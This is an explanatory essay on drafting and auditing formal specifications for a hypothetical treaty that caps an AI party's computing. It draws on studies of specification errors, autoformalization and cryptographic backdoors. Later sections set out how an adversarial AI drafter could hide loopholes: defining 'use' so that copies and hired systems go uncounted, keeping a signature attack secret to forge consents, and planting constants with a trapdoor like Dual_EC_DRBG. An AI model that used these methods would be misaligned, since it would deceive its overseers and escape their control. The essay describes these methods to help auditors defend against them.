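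Participants in this experiment had to answer questions about every possible plan, which is harder than translating a formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested translation with students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. Students got 23–24% of translations from LTL into English wrong, and 47% of those from English into LTL. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong. Reading was easier than writing, but even experienced readers misread some short formulas.

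Two of the commonest mistakes would matter a great deal in a treaty:

- **Leaving out "always".** In LTL, a bare statement applies only to the first moment. "Use is at most 1,000" would limit the AI party on the first day and never again.
- **Misreading "until".** In LTL, "x until y" also promises that y will happen. Suppose the treaty says that the AI party stays under the limit until the council consents. If the council never consents, the AI party breaks the clause however little computing it uses. About half of the students in one round, and nine of eleven in another, missed this promise.

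More recently, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied AI-written specifications in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, each a line of code that states what must be true of the function's output. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, and neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

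In this study, a "faulty" assertion was too strict, meaning it rejected some correct output, but one that was too loose could still count as correct. The clearest example is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, where 92% of participants accepted the correct assertion and 10% caught the faulty one. But an empty list satisfies the "correct" assertion, which is the same gap as in the GPT-4 specification that Lahiri discussed. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described its function. Their ratings of the correct assertions correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs each could detect. Programmers are therefore probably poor judges of looseness too, although the study tested that less directly.

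Human review is still worth doing. In *AuXSpec* (2026), reviewers went through 300 problems that had formal specifications and found errors in 21 of them, though nobody knows how many errors they missed. The specifications themselves contained 14 known errors, and review alone caught nine of these. In all nine cases, a machine-checked proof had already shown that the specification agreed with a version a computer could run, but both versions contained the same mistake.

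### Why plain wording can mislead

The capture-the-flag experiment presented its specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Readers who understand every phrase still have to search for a plan that meets all the conditions but loses anyway. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped searching once they found a plan that won.

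In a smaller study by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers who thought aloud took a similar shortcut, often comparing an assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase. This works when part of the description has no counterpart in the code, but less well when every phrase has a counterpart and one of those counterparts behaves oddly in some case. Participants who looked for a failing example usually already suspected a fault. In the main experiment, programmers who wrongly accepted a faulty assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the fault took 123.

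Readers also assume that familiar words have their everyday meaning. One version of LTL uses "after" to mean "in the next step". Students wrote formulas such as "red after not red", as they would in English, and the software accepted them but interpreted them differently. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state", which seems to have helped. An unfamiliar name at least prompts readers to look up its meaning.

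Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. Kaufman and Murali added plain English comments to some assertions, and even accurate comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. With comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants got 54% right, compared with 63% with no comment, although that comparison was only anecdotal. Their confidence, however, rose significantly, from 3.99 to 4.25 on a five-point scale. A smooth summary can make readers think they understand the code when they understand only the summary. The same could happen if an AI system translated the formal text back into prose for the signatories.

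Readability ratings are therefore weak evidence. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions for helping them understand the program and for capturing what it should do. The students did not have to find planted errors, a task closer to a treaty auditor's work.

### When the screen and the checker disagree

A careful reader can still misunderstand a specification if the text on the screen differs from what the checker accepts. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk called one form of this problem Pollack-inconsistency, after the researcher Randy Pollack. A proof assistant stores formulas in an internal form and prints them for people to read. It is Pollack-inconsistent if it can prove a true formula but print it as text that would be false if someone typed it back in. The proof is valid, but the reader believes the system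 has proved something else.

Lean lets users define their own notation, which mathematicians value because it keeps statements short. But a definition hundreds of lines above the computing clause could make ≤ mean ≥. The clause would still look right, and the kernel would correctly check a proof of the opposite limit.

Some traps need no special notation. To a signatory, these two conditions look the same:

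> use(d) ≤ 1000
>
> 1000 − use(d) ≥ 0

If *use* is a natural number, the condition 1000 − *use* ≥ 0 is always true in Lean. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 1000 − 5000 as 0. The AI party could use any amount of computing and still comply.

A proof can also rest on a hidden axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could put the axiom "every member consents every day" in a file that the proof imports, and compliance would then be easy to prove. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list deserves an explanation.

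In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used such an extra axiom to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains how. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean normally evaluates a function by its definition, but a proof may also run the compiled code, which is faster. The company used both methods on the same call to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

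Lean's editor showed its usual check marks beside the proof. The kernel had no bug; the proof made it rely on the compiler, and that reliance was listed as a fourth axiom. Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within five days.

Comparator, a Lean tool for checking proofs from an untrusted source, guards against several of these tricks. The human side keeps a trusted file that contains the clause without a proof, and the AI party submits its own file with the proof. Comparator checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, that the proof uses only approved axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Because Comparator compares the internal forms, the AI party can't get a different theorem accepted by redefining ≤ in its file.

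But Comparator does not check the trusted file itself, so if the misleading line is in that file, Comparator will enforce it. The human side should therefore ban new notation from the trusted file and import only libraries it has vetted. Auditors can also have Lean print the clause with all notation switched off, which is hard to read but shows which operation each symbol stands for.

The string bug points to another gap that neither tool covers. If the AI party's metering program used the faulty function, a proof about the function's logical definition could still use only the three standard axioms, and Comparator would accept it. But the compiled program in the data centre could behave differently from that definition.

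### Three cases to predict before signing

Asking signatories whether they understand a clause tells the delegation little. A better test is to give them cases and ask what the clause allows. Here is the computing clause in controlled English, with a minimum council size to deal with the empty council:

> For every day, at least one of these is true:
>
> (a) the AI party uses at most 1,000 units on that day;
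>
> (b) the council has at least 5 members on that day, and every member consents for that day.

In Lean-like notation it becomes:

```
∀ d : Day,
  use d ≤ 1000 ∨
  (5 ≤ size (council d) ∧ ∀ m ∈ council d, consents m d)
```

Here `consents m d` means that member m has signed a consent marked for day d. A signatory should decide whether the text allows each of these cases before reading on:

1. On Monday the council has only four members. All four consent in the morning, and the AI party then uses 1,200 units.
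2. On Tuesday the AI party uses 1,400 units before noon. All seven members sign a consent for Tuesday that evening.
3. On Wednesday the AI party asks for 1,200 units and all seven members consent. It uses 50,000.

The text forbids Monday's use because four members are too few. It allows Tuesday's because it doesn't require consent to come before the use. It also allows Wednesday's because a consent covers the day without specifying an amount. The controlled English is easier to read than the Lean version, but it has the same two loopholes. A reader who checks it phrase by phrase will find nothing wrong.

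Three cases are too few for a test, since someone guessing at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting them all right. With ten cases and a pass mark of nine, the chance falls to 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The text should forbid about half the cases, so that someone who always answers "allowed" doesn't pass. The AI party shouldn't choose the cases. For a text in Catala, a tool could suggest candidates. In *CUTECat*, Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2025) generated hundreds of thousands of cases that together covered every branch of the housing benefits code, and worked on making them understandable to lawyers.

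Signatories may need practice first. Siu and colleagues suggest training people to look for ways around a rule, as auditors do, and showing them examples of behaviour alongside each specification. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because people who see only one tend to approve it. A delegation could show its signatories two versions of the computing clause, one that requires consent before use and one that doesn't, and ask which one forbids Tuesday's use.

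Signatories should write down their predictions separately, before anyone runs the cases. If one person gets a case wrong, they may have misread the clause, but if most get the same case wrong, the delegation should rewrite the clause, even if the drafter can show that the text matches the intended meaning exactly.

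## When an AI translates the prose: how meaning is lost without intent to deceive

People who can't write every clause in logic will probably write the treaty in prose and have an AI system translate it, a process called autoformalization. Even if the AI has no stake in the treaty and tries to get it right, its translation can compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed, but allow something nobody intended.

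*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on translating prose into logic and separates two standards. One is that the prose and the formal text mean the same thing in the respects that matter for the task. The other is a test a computer can run in place of that judgement. Compiling is a very weak test of this kind, because Lean would accept the computing clause with a limit of 1,000, 10,000 or zero.

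### From a sentence to text that compiles

To translate the computing clause, an AI system has to decide what ambiguous words mean, choose definitions and quantifiers ("every", "some"), handle edge cases and get the result to compile. It may do all this in one pass, and any of these steps can change the meaning.

The phrase "a day" could mean a calendar day or any period of 24 hours. If it means a calendar day, the AI party can use 1,000 units just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. Either reading is defensible, but the negotiators may never learn which one the translator chose. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such ambiguities. The researchers showed eight models mathematical statements with Lean translations, but withheld the surrounding text. Without that text, the translation was right on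 one reading and wrong on another in 85 cases. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, recognized only 28.2% of these cases. In the others, it usually supplied its own assumption and gave a definite verdict.

The translator also has to define any term that the library lacks. A "member" could be anyone on the council's list when the treaty was signed, or anyone on the list when consent is sought. Under the first definition, someone who has since resigned can still give or refuse consent.

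Quantifiers are easy to put in the wrong order. Suppose the negotiators add that the council can lift the limit for good by unanimous consent. With ∃ for "there is", a translator could write either of these:

> ∃d. ∀m ∈ Council. consented(m, d)
>
> ∀m ∈ Council. ∃d. consented(m, d)

The upper formula requires a single day on which every member consented. The lower one requires only that each member consented on some day, so seven members who each agreed once, in seven different years, would satisfy it.

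*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives a Java example of translations that mishandle edge cases. The prose assertion is that after a program inserts an element at a valid position in a list, the list holds that element at that position. One translation left out insertion at the end of the list. Another crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no value", but an AI judge that compared it with the prose gave it a perfect score.

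In Lean, a missing case may not even cause a crash, because Mathlib fills it with a default value, as it does for the zeta function at s = 1. Suppose the treaty says that the limit applies until the first day on which every member consents. Mathlib has a function, sInf, that returns the smallest number in a set, so a translator might number the days from 0 and write:

> firstDay = sInf {d | ∀m ∈ Council. consented(m, d)}
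>
> ∀d. d < firstDay → use(d) ≤ 1000

If the council never consents, the set is empty, and sInf returns 0. No day comes before day 0, so the limit never applies.

Finally, the translator revises its draft until Lean accepts it, and these revisions can also change the meaning. Suppose the meter reports fractions of a unit, but the draft records usage as a whole number. Lean rejects the mismatch, so the translator rounds each request down. A request for 0.9 units now counts as zero, and the AI party can make as many such requests as it likes.

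*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both obvious and hidden errors from an attempt to formalize legal statements with a language model. In one case the model called a function that did not exist, which the researchers noticed at once because the code would not run. The hidden errors were in code that ran normally. One check always returned "true", and the model left out time limits unless the researchers explicitly asked for them. The researchers found the hidden errors in three of the statements only while preparing the paper.

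### Statements, proofs and theories

The word autoformalization covers three tasks of very different difficulty. Translating a statement means putting one sentence, such as a treaty clause, into logic using terms that are already defined. Translating a proof means turning a prose argument for a fixed formal statement into steps that the checker accepts. Translating a theory means translating the definitions too, along with everything that depends on them.

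A proof checker can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been wrong.

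Meaning is lost because the model keeps revising its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the prose. If the prose argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it with a different one.

In a treaty, replacing one proof with another does not affect the verdict on compliance, which depends only on the final theorem. But the council may want a readable explanation of why the metering program is safe, for instance to judge whether the data centre can change its meters. A valid Lean proof is not evidence that this explanation is correct.

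### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The same thing happened with one of the best-known AI results of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September, OpenAI released a proof that their solutions can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in finite time. The company published a prose paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they don't match.

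One difference is in an estimate about a function F and an operation N, which takes the rate of change of a function in a fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the result of undoing that operation on F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For constants Cₘ and Kₘ, the two versions are:

> Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
>
> Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

To control m derivatives of the result, the paper's estimate requires m + 4 derivatives of F, and the Lean version requires m + 5. The Lean estimate is therefore weaker. It follows from the paper's estimate but does not imply it.

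The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it uses a different sum. Both versions break F into waves and add up their contributions. For a wave of frequency k, undoing N can multiply the contribution by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. If the proof controls m + 4 derivatives of F, the waves in F shrink like (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4). Together these factors leave (1 + |k|)⁻³, which has a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof sums (1 + |k|)⁻⁴ instead, which requires one more derivative.

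The other difference is in a bound on a pressure term, which the paper uses to show that a certain flow is the only solution. The paper's bound depends on how far apart two supposed solutions are within a region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the gap between them changes, and a simple rearrangement doesn't turn it into the paper's bound. The argument also differs, partly because the Lean proof avoids a theorem that the paper takes from earlier work.

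GPT-6 Astra described each of these differences in just over three minutes when the researchers pointed it to the right lemma or bound. The researchers took much longer to check the differences by hand, and they expect there are others.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. These positions are compatible, because the formal theorem can be correct while the prose proof remains unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the prose proof is correct. A mathematician who wants to use the m + 4 estimate still has to verify it independently.

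An intermediate estimate in a proof can change without harm if the remaining steps still lead to the right final statement. A treaty clause is itself the final statement, so no later step would expose a similar change.

### What the theorem on ambiguity rules out

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfect translator is impossible in general. In their example, an author takes an equation p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 with whole-number coefficients and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

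The algebra is trivial, but r may not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no such s. A faithful translator should report that the remark can't be translated. A translator that uses sInf will get s = 0 and r = 1, and Lean will accept the result.

To know when to decline, the translator has to determine whether s exists. If the equation has nine or more unknowns besides n, no program can do this for every such equation. The proof encodes computer programs as equations so that s exists exactly when the encoded program runs forever on at least one input. No program can always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input, which is known as the halting problem. Even a machine that could do this could not always tell whether s exists. More complicated definitions of s make the problem harder still, without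 limit.

The theorem therefore rules out a method that takes any mathematical text and always returns either a faithful translation or a correct report that none exists. A particular treaty may still have a faithful translation, because its drafters only have to settle whether their own terms refer to something, and they can choose terms for which this is easy. Where they can't know, they can write the uncertainty into the clause. For example, nobody can prove in advance that the council will ever consent unanimously, but the clause can say that the limit applies every day until it does, without defining a "first day".

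The theorem also covers only one source of trouble, a hidden assumption that something exists. Words like "consent" are hard to translate for other reasons.

### How often translations are faithful

The best-studied case is the program contract, which states what inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, had GPT-5 write ten contracts for each of 164 Python functions, using only the functions' descriptions and signatures. About 81% of the contracts raised no false alarm, meaning that a verifier found no violation in a correct program within a minute. But only 39.5% of these also rejected every faulty program in the test set, so about three in five were too loose. The figure fell to 29.9% when the verifier itself had to find the inputs that exposed each fault. One contract that was too loose, written by an earlier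 method, was for a function that should return a number's largest prime factor. It accepted any prime factor, so for 30 it would have accepted 2 as well as 5.

Newer models do better. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., May 2026) tested how well AI agents could write specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, using Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. The agents could revise their drafts against sample cases. The researchers ran the finished specifications on hidden tests, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all the tests on 77.8% of the problems, and other frontier models on 51.1–57.8%. The true rates are probably lower, because measured success kept falling as the researchers added tests. The agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

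*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-generated files in which Verus had already verified the program against its contract. Only 42.3% passed three further checks, which tested whether the contract was trivial, whether it handled sample cases correctly and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference. Some of the others may be correct, since a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference, but 23.6% got at least one sample case wrong. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o.

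One of these contracts was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. The contract specified the list's length but did not require the list to come from the collection. Given [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the contract. A treaty text would have the same flaw if it required seven valid signatures but did not require the signers to be council members.

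*Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He et al., 2026) cites a rate of 71.4% for the best method on statements in Euclidean geometry, when people had already formalized all the underlying definitions.

The most encouraging results for law come from tax forms. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima et al., 2026) had models translate US tax forms and their instructions into Lean programs more than 10,000 lines long, then compared the programs' results with tax returns that accountants had prepared. In a single pass, GPT-5.5's program got 17.5% of the returns entirely right, Claude Opus 5.5's got 52.5%, and GPT-6's got 95%. GPT-6 reached 100% after one round of correcting its program against a separate set of completed returns.

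The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 suggests that error rates can fall quickly. But tax forms are a favourable case, because their instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and need less interpretation than a statute. They also come with worked answers for nearly every cell, which makes mistakes easy to locate, although even a perfect score covers only the returns in the test. A new treaty would have no worked answers until people wrote them.

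There is less evidence on statutes themselves. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to translate rules from Texas's transport and wildlife codes into logic, back into prose and into logic again. The prose had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original when the two logical versions disagreed as when they agreed. This shows that disagreement is a useful warning sign, but not how often the translations are wrong.

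AI judges can help find errors, but they miss some. *Do LLMs Game Formalization? (2026)* used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for three types of error: fabrication, where the formal text contains an assumption with no source in the prose; mistranslation; and omission. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found six where the judge missed a subtle error, such as one property being substituted for another.

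### Why defined terms need auditing before clauses

A faulty definition usually does more damage than a faulty clause because it affects every clause that uses it. Feng and colleagues trace an example to a linear algebra textbook, which says early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A Lean version of one of its exercises covered only the complex numbers. It looked correct when compared with the exercise alone, which doesn't repeat what F means. Experts accepted it into the ProofNet benchmark, and other experts later corrected it. If other theorems had relied on it, they would have been limited to the complex numbers too.

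Min and colleagues describe a formal theory as a tower. In geometry, the bottom layer contains basic notions such as points, and the next contains angles and triangles built from them. Notation and helpful lemmas come above that, and the theorems people care about are at the top. The 71.4% success rate applies only to the top layer. As of April 2026, Min and colleagues knew of no method that even attempted the lower layers.

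In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reactions of Lean users. One looked through a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find any formalized statement without a fatal error. Another said the system's successes in algebraic geometry seemed to be exactly the results already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

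A treaty on computing would need its own basic definitions, such as "use", "day", "member" and "consent". The human side should audit these before any clause, starting with the terms that the others depend on. If "use" counts only the requests that the meter granted, every limit in the treaty ignores computing that bypassed the meter, however carefully someone has checked the limits. Once the auditors approve a definition, any change to it should require a new audit of every clause that relies on it.

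Auditors also shouldn't stop at the first mistake. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra was about 93% accurate at telling whether a translation contained any error. But it located every error in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more errors. Repeated attempts helped little. On average, the models in the study missed nearly two thirds of the errors in all three attempts.

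Astra did far better once the intended reading was explicit. For the 85 ambiguous statements, the researchers also supplied context that fixed the meaning, once making the translation right and once making it wrong. Astra judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. Before anyone translates a clause, negotiators can therefore write down which reading of each defined term they have chosen. For example, they can specify that a day runs from midnight to midnight UTC and that a member is anyone on the council's list at that moment.

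## When the more capable party drafts the terms in its own interest

An honest translator's mistakes can help either side. If the AI party drafts the formal text and wants more freedom than the negotiators meant to give it, the mistakes will tend to help the AI party and will be where auditors are least likely to look. It will also make some gains without any mistakes, because prose usually leaves several readings open and a drafter can choose the one it prefers.

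Nobody has had to audit a treaty that an AI system wrote, but for decades people have relied on cryptographic standards that a better-informed institution helped write. That institution was usually the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and also breaks foreign codes. The NSA's record on these standards is mixed, which makes it a useful comparison.

### Choosing among defensible readings

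In the computing clause, "use" could mean the computing that the AI party reserves, that its programs start, that they finish, or that the data centre bills for. A job that the AI party cancels just before the end would count as started but not finished. All four readings are defensible, so an auditor who checks only whether the translation is correct will accept any of them.

A simple model shows how much the choice can matter. Give each reading a value to the human side between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each reading independent of the others. A neutral drafter, who picks without regard to these values, gives the human side 0.5 on average. An adverse drafter picks the reading that is worst for people. The worst of four values is above x only if all four are, which has probability (1 − x)⁴, so its average is:

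> ∫₀¹ (1 − x)⁴ dx = 1/5 = 0.2

With n readings, the human side gets 1/(n + 1) on average, so vaguer prose, which allows more readings, helps an adverse drafter. With nine readings, the human side would get 0.1 on average.

The model assumes that whatever is good for one side is bad for the other. If the AI party's preferences were unrelated to the human side's, its choice would still leave people with 0.5 on average. A real treaty would fall between these two cases. The AI party would like "use" to cover as little as possible, but both sides might want it defined as something a meter can measure.

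The human side can recover much of the loss by asking to see alternatives:

| Who chooses among the four readings | Average value to the human side |
|---|---|
| The AI party, against human interests | 0.2 |
| People, from the two worst readings, which the AI party offers | 0.4 |
| A neutral drafter | 0.5 |
| People, from all four | 0.8 |

To get 0.8, people need a complete list of readings and have to know which one is best for them. An AI party that supplies the list can leave out the readings it dislikes. In contract law, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it.

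### Narrowing a definition far from the clause

A drafter can leave a clause untouched and change what its words refer to. Suppose the computing clause is on page 2 of the formal text, in exactly the form the negotiators approved. The definition of *use* is on page 60 and the definition of *AIParty* on page 140:

> use(d) = the sum of units(p, d) over all programs p ∈ AIParty
>
> AIParty = {p | fingerprint(p) = H}

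Here units(p, d) is the amount of computing that program p uses on day d. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all the numbers that make up an AI model, and H is the fingerprint of the model that signed the treaty. The drafter can reasonably defend this definition because it prevents any other program from passing itself off as the AI party.

But changing even one of those numbers changes the fingerprint, so *AIParty* excludes any altered copy of the model and any successor. It also excludes other companies' systems that the AI party hires to do its work. On one day, the original might use 900 units, 40 altered copies 900 units each, and two hired systems 2,500 units each. The total is 41,900 units, but use(d) counts only the original's 900, so the AI party can prove that it complied.

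Comparator would not help, because the narrow definition is in the trusted file that it protects. Reading page 2 closely would not help either, because an auditor has to follow *use* to page 60 and *AIParty* to page 140, and then think of programs that a person would count but the definition leaves out. The last step is the hardest, because nothing in the text shows what is missing.

Counting all the computing in a building, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' cautious approach, would catch the copies in that building but not a system hired elsewhere. The human side could extend the idea to programs by counting everything that does work for the AI party unless it is on a list of exceptions, though someone would still have to define "does work for". An omission from the list would make the clause stricter, so the AI party would have a reason to point it out.

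### Relying on facts that only the drafter knows

A text can also be accurate, with no errors for auditors to find, and still favour the side that knows more. Suppose the negotiators define a unit of computation as a fixed number of multiplications, and the AI party has privately found a way to do its work with a tenth as many. A limit of 1,000 units then allows the AI party as much work as 10,000 units would using the method the human negotiators know.

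A recent attack on a signature scheme shows how such a gap in knowledge could arise. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

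HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognizing when two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have the same shape. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid until Mythos did. This reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

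Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026 and published it in July. An AI party might instead have kept the attack secret and proposed HAWK-256 for the council's consents. The treaty would say, as the negotiators wanted, that a member consents by signing with a secret key, and experts would vouch for the scheme. The AI party could then forge all seven signatures. Questioning HAWK's designers about their motives would not have revealed the weakness, because they had hidden nothing.

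A party with secret knowledge doesn't always use it against the other side. In the 1970s the US government adopted a cipher from IBM as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES relies on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. IBM had consulted the NSA, and neither would fully explain how IBM had chosen the entries. Critics suspected the tables contained a weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

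Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of messages with a chosen difference. DES resisted it unusually well, and even small changes to its tables could make the cipher much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974. They had designed the tables to resist it and kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA.

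The tables had strengthened the cipher, but for more than a decade outsiders had no way to know that. DES did have a serious weakness in its 56-bit keys, which critics had complained were too short from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. If a treaty contained an unexplained choice, auditors could infer that the drafter knew something they didn't, but not whether the drafter was using that knowledge against them.

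### Choosing constants with hidden properties

The drafter of a treaty may know something about a number in it that nobody can work out from the number itself. The standard example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA promoted and the US standards institute, NIST, approved in 2006. Encryption programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can often read the messages.

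The method uses points on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which two points can be "added" to give a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. Computers do this quickly, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to reverse it and find the number. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state, and at each step it computes:

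> output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
>
> next state = x(sP)

where x(…) is the point's horizontal coordinate. Whoever chose the constants could have picked a secret number d first and then arranged that P = dQ. That person can break the generator in three steps:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the point sQ.
2. Multiply that point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives the generator's next state.
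3. Use that state to predict the next output, and discard any candidates that predict it wrongly.

After that, the attacker can predict every output until the generator gets fresh randomness. Anyone else sees only two ordinary points and can't calculate d or show that nobody knows it.

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom described such a trapdoor in a patent application as early as 2005. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft demonstrated the problem at a cryptography conference, without accusing anyone of having planted it. They suggested a simple repair, choosing a new random Q for each generator. But NIST kept the method until 2014, months after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to an NSA backdoor. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, treats the backdoor as established. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes some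 comfort from the episode, noting in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that the design looked wrong to people immediately and that library authors had to be paid to implement it.

Reviewers had found the possible trapdoor seven years before NIST acted. They couldn't prove that anyone held the secret number, and NIST did not require whoever supplied the points to prove that nobody did. The same thing could happen in a treaty that uses a random number generator to pick data centres for surprise inspections. If the AI party chose the generator's constants, it might be able to predict every inspection, and the auditors could only point out that this was possible.

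### The curve seeds and their missing history

NIST's standard elliptic curves raised the same suspicion for 26 years, apparently without cause. NIST published them in 2000, and they now protect much of the web. A hash function derives one parameter of each curve from a seed, an arbitrary-looking number that the NSA supplied without explanation. Because the hash is unpredictable, the NSA could not have chosen a weak curve directly, but it could have tried seed after seed until one produced a weak curve.

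The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled that the seeds were hashes of a joke, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", but couldn't reproduce the phrase. He died in 2023, and that year Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find it. On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* gave the answer as "just timestamps".

Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found it in under half an hour. Claude ignored the joke and guessed that the original program had used a random number generator typical of the 1990s. It compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the top bit positions in each 32-bit block were always zero, as lrand48, a common generator, would produce. Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal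 state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The ten starting times it recovered all fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

Valsorda wrote a new program that follows the recipe and confirmed the result. Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, so one selection rule remains unknown. The origins of one other curve's seed and several curves' starting points are also unexplained.

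The recipe makes manipulation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A dishonest drafter could have run the generator for every second of those eleven months and kept the start time that gave the most useful curve. That would have allowed roughly 30 million attempts per curve, so the drafter could expect to find a weak curve only if at least about one in 30 million were weak. With unrestricted seeds, the drafter could have found a far rarer kind of weak curve. Valsorda already thought a secret weakness unlikely, citing an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that academics would have discovered any class of weak curves large enough for the NSA to use.

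Solinas probably told the truth as he remembered it, but his account was wrong. A record from 1997 would have settled the matter quickly. For a treaty, the drafter should supply every constant together with a program that generates it and a reason for each choice in that program. This still leaves the drafter some freedom because, as Valsorda points out, people can give rational arguments for many different choices. If the program involves ten choices with four reasonable options each, the drafter can select from 4¹⁰ (more than a million) constants and defend any of them.

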